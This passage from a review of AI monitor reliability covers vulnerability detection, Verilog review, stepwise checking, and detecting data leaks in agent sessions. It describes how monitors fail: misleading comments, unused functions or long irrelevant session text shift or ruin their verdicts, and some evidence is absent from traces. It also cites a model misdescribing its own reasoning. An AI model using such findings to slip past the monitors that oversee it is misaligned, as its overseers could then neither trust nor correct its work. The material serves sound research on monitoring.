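Codex missed 38% of the known vulnerabilities, and Claude Code missed 28%. The vulnerabilities they missed tended to be in larger files. In one C file of more than 17,000 lines, a function returned early without freeing memory that the code had reserved by calling `nlmsg_new`, a function specific to the project. Both agents searched the file for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified this one, so they never considered whether the memory was freed.

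Li and colleagues found that in 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++, and 40 of Claude Code's 45, the agent either lacked information about what a relevant function did or did not examine the place where the code called it. Some of the remaining misses came from branching. In the image editor ImageMagick, Claude Code accepted a function because it freed its memory near the end, but the function could exit earlier without reaching that line.

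Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the missing knowledge by giving four tools a list of each project's own functions for reserving and freeing memory, while changing nothing else. The table shows how many of 50 known memory leaks each tool then found.

| Tool | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 (80%) | 48 (96%) |
| Codex | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) |
| CodeQL (traditional analyser) | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |
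| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 (specialised detector) | 0 (0%) | 24 (48%) |

With the list, the agents found most of the leaks they had previously missed, although the files were just as long and had just as many branches. So neither length nor branching had prevented them from finding those leaks. Their main difficulty was finding out what the project's own functions did. The experiment does not show what happened to false alarms.

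### Can context explain both results?

Scores were higher for longer functions in MegaVul, but larger files were associated with more misses in whole projects. The difference could depend on whether the extra code gives the monitor evidence it could not otherwise see. Wu and colleagues showed the model each function alone, so a short function might depend on a check that the model could not see. A longer function is more likely to contain both a dangerous operation and the code that makes it safe. An agent working on a whole project can already open any file, so a larger file gives it no new access and could make the relevant evidence harder to find.

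The memory-leak experiment supports the second half of that account. The first half is untested, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how much of the necessary evidence each function contained. Their trend could also appear if models flagged longer functions more often, in which case there is no improvement to explain. File size is only correlated with misses, and large files may contain harder faults. The two studies also cover very different lengths. A function in MegaVul counted as long at 90 lines, while the hardest files in the project study had thousands of lines.

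If a monitor's difficulty is searching the code, it should do better when another program extracts the relevant parts first. The project study offers some support for this, because file size had little effect on the misses of IRIS and a second specialised detector, INFERROI. Both use conventional program analysis to reduce the code to a compact map of the possible paths through it.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, found that a similar combination can remove false alarms. They collected 433 warnings that a static analyser had raised on advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. Developers had judged 328 of them false, spending an average of 10 to 20 minutes on each. The most effective method used program analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the reported fault, then asked a language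 model whether those conditions could all hold at once. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, leaving 7 to 20, and kept a high share of the real bugs. Du and colleagues still list long code and chains of interdependent conditions among the cases where language models fail.

### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor can also check a long artifact piece by piece, for example by judging each step of a solution or each action of an agent, and flag the whole artifact if any piece looks faulty. Suppose the artifact is sound and the monitor wrongly flags each piece with probability a. It passes any one piece with probability 1 − a. If the verdicts are independent, it passes all n pieces with probability (1 − a)^n, so:

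false positive rate for the whole artifact = 1 − (1 − a)^n

| False positive rate per piece | 12 pieces | 100 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 11% | 63% |
| 5% | 46% | 99% |

A monitor that wrongly flags one sound step in 100 would flag most sound artifacts with 100 steps. To flag no more than 5% of them, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 2,000.

The same assumption implies that the miss rate falls with length. Suppose one step is faulty and the monitor misses it 40% of the time. The monitor passes the whole artifact only if it misses that step and also passes every sound one, which has a probability of 40% × (1 − a)^(n − 1). If a, the false-alarm rate per sound step, is 1%, this probability is 36% for 12 steps and 15% for 100. The improvement comes entirely from false alarms on sound steps, which would send a human reviewer to the wrong place.

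*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) derives a version of the formula in which each check has its own false positive rate. This version applies to a monitor that compares two runs of a system on several features and flags any difference. In one of the paper's experiments, the runs always differed in some trivial way, so the formula predicted that language models following this rule would flag every harmless session. The models flagged 75.7% of them, because some ignored trivial differences instead of applying the rule literally.

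### Checking a solution step by step

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) tested eight monitors on solutions to hard physics questions, written in numbered steps. Language models wrote all 237 solutions, of which 130 were sound. In the stepwise test, the monitor saw the question and the solution through a given step, then decided whether that step introduced an error. A solution counted as flagged if the monitor flagged any of its steps.

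The share of sound solutions that models passed ranged from 17.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 96.7% for Claude Fable 5. If the sound solutions had about 12 steps each and the verdicts on steps were independent, these figures imply that DeepSeek wrongly flagged about 13% of sound steps and Fable about 0.3%. Even at Fable's rate, a monitor would flag about a quarter of sound solutions with 100 steps.

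The same monitors also judged complete solutions with a single verdict, without seeing the correct answer.

| | One verdict on the whole solution | One verdict per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions passed, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| Sound solutions passed, Claude Fable 5 | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| Misses, average of eight monitors | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, average of eight monitors | 63.7% | 61.4% |

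Neither DeepSeek nor Fable raised more false alarms when checking step by step. The averages imply that the eight monitors as a group passed about 65% of sound solutions under both methods. This is consistent with the formula, which takes the rate per step as given, because the monitors were evidently much less likely to flag a single step than a whole solution. An operator who switches to stepwise checking therefore cannot assume that the false positive rate for whole solutions will apply to each step.

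Misses rose slightly in the stepwise test, although extra chances to flag a solution should have reduced them. One likely reason is that the monitor could not see how the solution ended. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors use the conclusion to judge whether the reasoning went wrong. They also note that the test hid later steps, divided the text and required more decisions, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

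The assumption of independence is doubtful because the same model judges every step and reads overlapping text. To judge step 9, it rereads steps 1 to 8. If step 2 introduces an unusual but valid notation, the monitor may object to it there and each time it reappears. These repeated objections increase the number of wrongly flagged steps but not the number of wrongly flagged solutions.

Some sound solutions may also be much more likely than others to cause false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of the steps in sound solutions that use a particular method, and no steps in other sound solutions. If 10% of sound solutions use that method, the monitor's average false positive rate per step is 1%. The formula would predict that it flags 63% of sound solutions with 100 steps, but it can never flag more than 10% of sound solutions, however long they are.

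Unless false alarms on different steps are independent, an average false-alarm rate of a per step implies only that the rate for a whole n-step solution is between a and the smaller of n × a and 100%. For 12 steps at 1%, the range is 1% to 12%. For 100 steps, it is 1% to 100%, so the per-step rate is almost no help in predicting how many long solutions the monitor will flag. The operator has to measure that directly, on sound artifacts of the relevant length.

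### Longer agent sessions

Xu also tested the effect of length with less interference from other kinds of complexity. The monitor had to decide whether an AI service had leaked one customer's data to another. It received two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed between them, and a rule to block the session if the value the assistant stated also changed. Xu varied the length of the sessions from 2 to 64 turns by adding unrelated tool calls and results, which left the evidence and the comparison unchanged.

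Average balanced accuracy across seven models declined smoothly as the sessions grew, but no individual model followed that pattern. Five models held steady or improved, by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. Xu found nothing in these two models' results on short sessions that would have predicted the drop.

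When the monitor saw only one run, its balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. A single run contained no evidence of a leak, so the monitor could only guess, and extra length could not make its accuracy worse.

The seven models are all older, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the proportion that collapsed is weak evidence about current monitors. The experiment does show that irrelevant text alone can ruin the performance of a monitor that does well on short artifacts, but balanced accuracy does not show whether the two models began to miss leaks or to block harmless sessions.

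## Programming language, dialect and legacy style

A monitor can be given all the relevant code and still misjudge it because it applies the wrong rules for interpreting it. Three kinds of code make this more likely.

Some languages are rare in training data. COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s, still runs in many banks, but little of that code is public. A monitor trained on few examples of a language may misread programs written in it by applying rules from languages more common in its training data.

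Some code uses an unusual dialect of a common language. Engineers describe digital circuits in Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog, which permits some things that Verilog forbids. A monitor that applies Verilog's rules to SystemVerilog will flag legal code.

Other code follows old conventions in a familiar language. The 1989 C standard let a program call a function without declaring it, and the compiler assumed the function returned an integer. Later standards removed this rule. A monitor that requires modern declarations would flag every such call, including harmless ones. A monitor that can interpret only modern C might also miss a real fault. On most 64-bit computers, an integer of this type is half the size of a memory address, so the program loses half of any address the undeclared function returns.

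A monitor that misreads code can miss a fault or flag correct code. A monitor that applies a requirement found in neither the language nor the specification mainly produces false positives, although a flag raised for this reason still counts as a detection if the code happens to be faulty.

### Twelve models reviewing Verilog

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both error rates on 114 pairs of Verilog modules, which are circuit descriptions of 6 to 134 lines. The modules in each pair share a specification, but one passes its tests in simulation and the other fails them. Language models produced 97 of the faulty modules in real attempts at the task, and engineers wrote the faults in the other 17 by hand. The monitor saw the specification and one module, could not run anything, and had to call the module correct or buggy, or abstain.

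The first two results columns come from the main test, in which the model gave its verdict and then a short reason. For the last two, it had to reason step by step before giving a verdict.

| Model | False positives, verdict first | Misses, verdict first | False positives, reasoning first | Misses, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (extended thinking) | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
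| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% | 17.5% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 28.9% | 36.0% |
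| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% | 18.4% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 19.3% | 8.8% |

In the main test, eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false positive rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Together, the models flagged sound modules 325 times and passed faulty ones 59 times. Llama made 30 of those misses, and among the other eleven models, false positives outnumbered misses by nearly ten to one.

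GPT-4.1 is worse than Claude Haiku 5.5 at telling sound modules from faulty ones, with a d' of about 1.9 compared with Haiku's 3.9. Its miss rate is slightly lower than Haiku's because it flags most of what it reads (its criterion is about −1.2, compared with about 0.1 for Haiku). If one module in ten were faulty, about 16% of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct, compared with about 86% of Haiku's.

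The instructions may have contributed to the imbalance. They included a warning against assuming that code is correct because its syntax is valid, but none against inventing faults. Shahriar and colleagues' experiment showed how much such wording can change a model's verdicts.

### Why the models rejected sound modules

Mahmud read the rejections and found three recurring causes, one of which was misapplied Verilog semantics. One correct module shifts a four-bit number left and stores the result in an eight-bit wire. Verilog widens the number to eight bits before shifting it, so nothing is lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that the shift cut the result to four bits, and stated a confidence of 0.98.

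Monitors also missed bugs because they misread the language's semantics. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 mini both missed a bug in a Verilog module that assigns the value 20 to a four-bit constant. Four bits can hold at most 15, so Verilog silently stores 4, which the module already uses for a different state.

Another cause was that models invented requirements. They rejected modules over their timing, reset behavior or coding conventions when the specification contained no such requirements. This also happens with software. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* that models sometimes rejected correct Java and Python functions for being inefficient, although they were asked only whether the functions worked.

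The third cause was what Mahmud calls dialect purism, the rejection of legal SystemVerilog constructs. A classification of 86 false positives from five models gives a rough idea of how common each cause was. Of these, 38 mainly involved bit widths, state encoding and similar technical points, and 30 involved timing and reset conventions. Another 15 fell into a group that combines dialect with objections to undefined values and to latches, a type of memory element. The model contradicted its own verdict in the remaining three. GPT-4.1 mini produced 61 of the 86, so the proportions mostly reflect that model's errors. Neither version of Haiku made an error in the dialect group.

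Misapplying a dialect's rules can inflate a monitor's detection rate, as one faulty module shows. The specification required all changes of state to follow the clock, but the module could reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 flagged the module without mentioning the reset. They objected to the way it drove one of its outputs, which SystemVerilog permits. Scoring by verdict alone counts both responses as correct detections. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted that construct but overlooked the reset, which was its only miss in the main test.

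Mahmud checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct flags. Two language models judged the explanations, a third settled disagreements, and a person reviewed every claim of a nonexistent fault. About 94% of the explanations identified the real fault. Llama flagged 74% of the faulty modules but explained only 41% of them correctly.

The experiment tested only Verilog, so it cannot show that Verilog causes more false positives than other languages. Mahmud cites Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen, who found that language models also reject correct Python. The sound modules may also be easier to judge than new hardware code, since 97 of the pairs use reference designs from a public benchmark that models may have seen in training. One of the sound modules contradicts its specification. All twelve models rejected it, and these rejections count as false positives even though the models read the specification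 correctly.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so reasoning that comes after a verdict cannot influence that verdict. In 15 responses in the main test, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, accepted a module and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function. When the models reasoned first, they judged all 15 modules correctly.

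The reasoning-first prompt changed the order of the answer and added an instruction to trace the circuit's signals and timing step by step. Mahmud separated these two changes by running the missing combinations on the three models that had gained the most. Each cell gives false positives, then misses.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 58.8% / 1.8% | 53.5% / 2.6% | 38.6% / 3.5% |
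| Verdict first, with instruction to trace | 61.4% / 3.5% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% |
| Reason first | 33.3% / 10.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 27.2% / 2.6% |
| Reason first, with instruction to trace | 19.3% / 8.8% | 18.4% / 14.0% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. The instruction to trace lowered accuracy by about 1 point when the verdict still came first, and tripled the length of the answers. Both changes together raised accuracy by 13 points.

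Accuracy hides a difference between the models, which appears when the error rates are converted to d' and c.

| Model | d', verdict first → reasoning first | c, verdict first → reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9 → 2.2 | −1.2 → −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.9 → 2.0 | −1.0 → −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.1 → 2.8 | −0.8 → −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 → 0.9 | −0.2 → 0.1 |

Gemma became better at telling sound modules from faulty ones. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama mostly became more reluctant to flag anything. GPT-4.1 mini's false positives fell from 61 to 21 while its misses rose from 3 to 16, which is an improvement only if a missed hardware bug is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-4.1 falls in between, but its initial d' is very uncertain because it started with only two misses. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

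Asking a model repeatedly did not help. Mahmud asked each of three models about each module five times and took the majority verdict, but all five answers agreed in 93% to 94% of cases. A model that misunderstands a rule of the language will usually misunderstand it again.

### Rankings of languages that reverse

The review by Wu and colleagues that found higher scores for longer functions also compared languages. On functions from MegaVul, six models averaged an F1 of 0.680 in Java, 0.661 in C++ and 0.648 in C. On BigVul, another collection of real C and C++ functions, six of the seven models tested scored higher in C than in C++. Both differences between C and C++ were statistically significant, the second narrowly (p = 0.047).

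For MegaVul, Wu and colleagues suggest that models do better in languages with more public code to learn from. For BigVul, they suggest that C's simpler syntax makes faults easier to find. Each explanation predicts the wrong order on the other dataset. Their explanation for the reversal, that the datasets differ, is more convincing.

Scores for different languages should be compared with caution, partly because the kinds of flaw also differ. The common flaws in the MegaVul Java sample were missing permission checks, badly managed resources and unsafe handling of input. In C and C++, memory errors were the largest group. A higher score for Java could mean that models analyze Java better, or that a missing permission check is easier to spot than a misused pointer.

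The scores are also close together, and only the Java average is higher than the score from flagging every function. The method used earlier to estimate error rates for C gives Java a detection rate of about 89% and a false positive rate of about 72%, compared with 86% and 78% for C. Java's advantage would then come mainly from fewer false positives, but the Java estimate relies on only 165 of the 400 vulnerable functions.

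Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair comparison in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, although they mainly studied the code's surface features. They used programs people had submitted to one series of beginners' programming contests. For each language, they chose 200 problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and removed all comments. The incorrect programs ran but gave wrong answers. The table shows false positives, then misses, for four of the five languages and four of the six models.

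| Model | C++ | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% / 41.6% | 15.3% / 36.9% | 13.5% / 36.7% | 16.1% / 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.0% / 32.1% | 20.3% / 36.5% | 17.3% / 28.8% | 23.2% / 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.8% / 20.7% | 35.8% / 19.3% | 38.3% / 15.2% | 32.8% / 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% / 22.5% | 51.0% / 16.5% | 45.2% / 22.0% | 51.5% / 24.1% |

All four models had their highest balanced accuracy on Java and their lowest on JavaScript, but the gap was only 3 to 8 points. With 400 programs per language, the choice of programs alone could produce a gap of about 6 points. The agreement between models is weaker evidence of a language effect than it seems, because they all judged the same programs. If the JavaScript sample happened to contain harder cases, every model would have done worse on it.

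The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-4o flagged 10.5% of the sound C++ programs, while Llama flagged 45% of the same programs. GPT-4o also missed roughly two in five faulty programs, so unlike the Verilog reviewers, it erred towards accepting code. The over-rejection in Mahmud's results is therefore not a general property of language models reading code.

Crupi and colleagues found a much larger gap between languages. GPT-4-turbo, the best of their eight models at judging functions against a written description, flagged 28% of the sound Java functions and missed 50% of the faulty ones. In Python, it flagged 54% and missed 35%. By the formulas, the model was worse at telling sound functions from faulty ones in Python (d' of about 0.3, against 0.6 in Java) and more likely to flag functions overall (a criterion of −0.2, against 0.3). On Moon and colleagues' contest programs, GPT-4o's false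 positive rates for Java and Python differed by less than 2 percentage points.

To isolate the effect of language, a comparison would need programs of similar length in every language, with the same tasks, faults, share of faulty programs, labelling method and access to surrounding code. One approach is to write each program in several languages, add the same fault to a copy of each, and run tests to confirm that the sound versions behave the same across languages and that the faulty ones fail in the same way.

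Testing a monitor on translations of the same program would still have limits. Some faults exist in only some languages. A C program can write past the end of an array and corrupt memory, while Java stops the program with an error. Translated programs can also keep the habits of the original language, so a test on COBOL translated from Java might measure how the monitor responds to Java-like COBOL. And if one version of a program is in the monitor's training data, its familiarity with that program could be mistaken for skill in the language.

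### What the COBOL studies imply

Few, if any, published error rates exist for monitors reading COBOL. The 2026 research on language models and COBOL is mostly about writing and translating it, so it offers only indirect evidence about monitoring.

Models write COBOL badly. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o's programs compiled in 41.8% of attempts on a standard set of tasks and were correct in 16.4%. Several open models, including CodeLlama and StarCoder2, produced nothing that compiled. Scarce training data is a likely reason. By one estimate, organisations still use about 220 billion lines of COBOL, but a search of public repositories yielded only 40,829 distinct files after cleaning. The 31,492 that compiled, many only after automatic repair, contain about 38 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), whereas StarCoder2 was trained on more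 than 3 trillion tokens of code across all languages.

Models writing COBOL sometimes use syntax from other languages. In *COBOLAssist*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) sorted 980 compilation errors in COBOL written by three models and found that 17.2% involved incorrect use of functions. One model calculated a remainder by placing MOD between two values, as some other languages allow, but COBOL requires a function call. A monitor that makes the same mistake could approve the broken line or flag a correct one.

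A compiler would catch that mistake, so a monitor matters more for programs that compile but do the wrong thing. When GPT-4o could revise its programs using the compiler's error messages, the share that compiled rose to 95.9%, but only 29.5% were correct.

*SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of COBOL semantics that models get wrong when translating it into C. A short program asks for two pieces of text and prints a message if they match. If the user enters nothing, it still prints the message, because the GnuCOBOL compiler gives both variables the same starting value. C does not initialise local variables automatically. A monitor that reads the COBOL program by C's rules could wrongly report the use of an uninitialised variable. It could also miss a real fault if the program should have refused empty input.

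Monitors may do better than these results suggest, because monitoring requires a model to read COBOL, and models read it much better than they write it. In COBOL-Coder's translation tests, general-purpose models scored close to zero when translating Java to COBOL. Translating COBOL to Java requires a model to work out what the COBOL does, and on that task the specialised model reached 83.9% correct and much larger general-purpose models scored higher.

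That result comes from short exercises adapted from a Python benchmark, and the comparison models, such as GPT-4o, are old. A bank's programs may depend on shared data definitions in other files or use features specific to one compiler. A low score for writing COBOL also doesn't indicate which of a monitor's two error rates is likely to be worse. Someone deploying a monitor on COBOL would therefore need to measure both rates on programs from the system it will inspect, with sound and faulty versions run through the same compiler.

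### Comments, unused code and authorship

Legacy code can also look different without behaving differently, because it can collect outdated comments and unused functions. Moon and colleagues added similar material to their contest programs without changing the programs' behavior. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, with d' and c calculated from its error rates.

| Change to the program | False positives | Misses | d' | c |
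|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 36.5% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Comment says "correct code" | 11.9% | 48.2% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Comment suggests that the author is a novice | 24.0% | 32.2% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Comments describe a different task | 31.2% | 23.5% | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Eight unused functions | 10.7% | 53.4% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Every change moved the two error rates in opposite directions and left d' almost the same, so the material shifted the model's criterion, not its discrimination. Renaming variables can also shift verdicts, even though it does not change what a program does.

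Other models sometimes lost discrimination. When comments described the wrong task, GPT-4o's false positive rate on Java rose from 13.5% to 40.2% and its miss rate fell from 36.7% to 21.5%, which lowers d' from about 1.4 to 1.0. Moon and colleagues used a language model to write deliberately wrong comments, which may mislead more than ordinary outdated ones.

Legacy code can contain both outdated comments, which would make a monitor flag more, and unused functions, which would make it flag less. The monitor's false positive rate on such a program could be higher or lower than on modern code, or the same if the two effects happened to cancel out, which they might not do in another program. The result for unused functions also applies less broadly than it appears to in the table. A single unused function had no consistent effect across models and languages, and larger numbers were tested only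 with Gemini on Python.

Asking the model to write test cases before judging reduced the effect of misleading comments on Gemini from about 12 points to 3. It helped less against the comment that called the code correct. On unaltered programs, it also raised false positives from 20% to 36%, while lowering misses only from 37% to 30%.

Comments about who wrote the code are only claims, and a monitor may respond differently to code that people or models actually wrote. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer did better on human-written code than on code written by Codex. However, human and AI authors may make different mistakes, so the difference in detection is not necessarily a reaction to style.

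*Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggests, more specifically, that a model favours code from its own family because the style is similar. Mahmud found a similar effect in the two judges that checked the Verilog explanations. Both rated explanations by their own developer's models more favourably, by up to 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A family's style may be easier to recognise in written explanations than in a few dozen lines of Verilog.

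## Opacity: when the monitor cannot see the evidence

Even a monitor with perfect command of a programming language can reach the wrong verdict because it lacks evidence. Opacity is the degree to which the evidence needed for a correct verdict is missing or unreadable in the monitor's input.

### Absent, unreadable and unused evidence

Suppose a function called `isAdmin` returns "true" for every user. A monitor can see the fault because the name shows that the function should pick out administrators. If a tool renames the function `f`, that evidence is gone, and the monitor sees only a function that always returns "true", which may be what the programmer wanted. If the tool instead encodes the whole file, the evidence is still there, but only a monitor that can decode the file can use it. If the monitor reads the original function and approves it anyway, it has failed to use visible evidence.

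*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same three failures in monitors that read reasoning traces. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives an example of absent evidence. Researchers who examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, so no monitor could learn about the lookup table from that description.

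A wrong verdict looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the evidence is absent, it has to come from another source. If the monitor can't read the evidence, the remedy is a translation or a monitor that can read it. If the monitor overlooks the evidence, it may only need better instructions.

### A limit on balanced accuracy

Xu, who also ran the experiment on longer agent sessions, proves that the evidence in a trace limits every monitor that reads only that trace:

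balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the visible traces of sound runs differ from those of faulty runs. For any set of possible traces, some share of sound runs and some share of faulty runs produce a trace in the set. TV is the largest difference between these two shares across all such sets. It is 0 if sound and faulty runs produce every trace equally often, and 1 if no trace could come from both.

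The proof takes four steps.

1. Let A be the set of traces that the monitor passes. It passes a share P₀(A) of the sound traces and a share P₁(A) of the faulty ones.
2. The monitor flags the remaining faulty traces, which are a share 1 − P₁(A).
3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two correct shares, ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].
4. The last bracket is the difference for one particular set, A. TV is the largest difference for any set, so the bracket cannot exceed TV.

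A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors, so its balanced accuracy is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the same limit. A monitor reaches the limit if it passes exactly the traces that sound runs produce more often than faulty runs.

The limit also applies to the two error rates directly. Balanced accuracy is one minus their average, so:

false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ 1 − TV

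Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other but cannot bring the sum below 1 − TV.

In Xu's main test, as in the test on longer sessions, a run is faulty if an AI service leaks another customer's data. A user asks for a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The monitor reads the exchange but cannot look up the user's record. Xu varied how often a leaked value was obviously the wrong kind of detail.

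| TV | What faulty runs show when the user asks for an address | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Lowest possible sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always a plausible address | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | A plausible address half the time, otherwise something else, such as a blood group | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | Never an address | 100% | 0% |

When TV is 0.5, the best monitor flags every blood group and passes every address, so it raises no false alarms but misses half of the leaks. When TV is 0, it can only guess. An earlier, hand-written set of values turned out to contain clues, so Xu ensured that the monitor had to guess by drawing two values from the same pool and tossing a coin to decide which one belonged to the user.

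An older result in computer security shows that no single trace can prove a leak of this kind, because a system without the leak could have produced the same trace. TV can still be above zero, and a monitor can do better than chance by flagging traces that such a system would rarely produce.

### Three parts of the shortfall

A monitor may also fall short of the limit. Xu divides the distance from perfect balanced accuracy (BA) into three parts:

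- irreducible: ½ − ½TV
- knowledge: ½(TV − TV_H)
- utilisation: ½ + ½TV_H − BA

TV_H is the largest difference that a monitor could exploit with its background knowledge. The irreducible part comes from absent evidence, so no monitor can remove it. The knowledge part comes from evidence that only a more knowledgeable monitor could use. The utilisation part comes from evidence that the monitor could have used but did not. Unreadable evidence belongs to the knowledge part, since a monitor that knew the code or the language would lose nothing.

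Three of Xu's conditions isolate one part each. The figures are averages over nine language models, with the shortfall in percentage points.

| Faulty runs show | TV | Balanced accuracy | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value interchangeable with the user's own | 0 | 50.6% | 50 | 0 | about 0 |
| The wrong kind of value | 1 | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |
| One particular value of the right kind, which sound runs never show | 1 | 49.8% | 0 | 50 | about 0 |

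Someone who knew the particular value could identify every leak in the last row, but the exchange doesn't reveal that value. In the middle row, a monitor only needs to know that a blood group is not an address. A 20-line program that compared each value with a list of valid ones scored 100% on the middle row. The best language model scored 70%, and several models gave nearly the same verdict regardless of the input.

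Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested with and without it, balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. When TV was 0, the same instruction left the models at chance (50.3% before, 49.2% after), as the limit requires. The models could therefore recognise most of the mismatches but had not looked for them before the instruction was added. The remaining 16-point gap could reflect weaker ability or another missing instruction.

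The nine models include the seven from the test of longer sessions, all released by mid-2025, and the small Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the nine, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were also in Yeadon and colleagues' physics test. When giving one verdict on a whole solution, they had balanced accuracies of 59.5% and 54.0%, compared with 84.4% for Claude Fable 5. Current monitors may therefore leave much less of the evidence unused than Xu's did. Xu detected no link between a model's general capability and its shortfall, but a sample of nine models was too small to detect any but a strong link. The irreducible part does not depend on the model.

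### Error rates when the evidence is absent

If TV is 0, a monitor flags sound and faulty traces at the same rate, apart from chance variation. Its discrimination is zero, and only its criterion determines how its errors divide between false alarms and misses.

In this situation, Xu gave the models a third option, which was to say they could not verify the session. This was the only justified answer, but they chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the sound sessions. Because Llama would raise almost no false alarms, an operator might conclude that it worked well. Claude would catch most leaks, but only because it blocked most sessions of either kind.

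### Running the request again

The missing evidence is outside the trace, so Xu gave monitors two runs that differed in the other customer's data, as in the test of longer sessions. Xu tested this with and without the rule for comparing the runs. In another condition, the monitor had only one run and had to imagine the second. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

| What the monitor received | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
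|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the user's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help because it added no information. The models' imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the four values in the pool. In 62% of cases, the models repeated the value they had already seen, and then nearly always approved the session because the two values agreed.

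The second run can also fail to reveal a leak if both versions of the other customer's data happen to contain the same value. With four equally likely values, this happens a quarter of the time, so a monitor that compares two runs perfectly has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. In a test of this setup, the models scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.8% with eight.

Deciding what to compare is a more serious problem, because an assistant words its answer differently each time and a leak can appear in a passing remark instead of the requested value. When models compared only the requested value, they wrongly flagged just 0.9% of sound sessions but caught only 1.4% of the leaks that appeared elsewhere. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of those leaks, but with the 75.7% false positive rate given earlier.

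Xu derives a rule for when watching another part of the answer is worthwhile. Suppose the parts already watched carry a share P of all leaks, the new part carries a share p, and it varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. If the parts vary independently, watching it raises balanced accuracy only when:

p(1 − q) ÷ q > P

For example, if the monitor already covers 80% of leaks, adding a part that carries another 10% helps only if that part varies harmlessly in fewer than one run in nine. Above that rate, the added false alarms outweigh the extra detections, even though the monitor covers more leaks.

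The remedy also needs testing on each kind of fault. Xu repeated the experiment on sycophancy, in which an assistant's verdict follows the user's stated opinion, and reversed that opinion in the second run. With two runs and a comparison rule, balanced accuracy averaged 83.9% but ranged from 50% to 100% across models. GPT-4o mini, which had scored above 90% on data leaks, did no better than chance.

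### Legibility and coverage of reasoning traces

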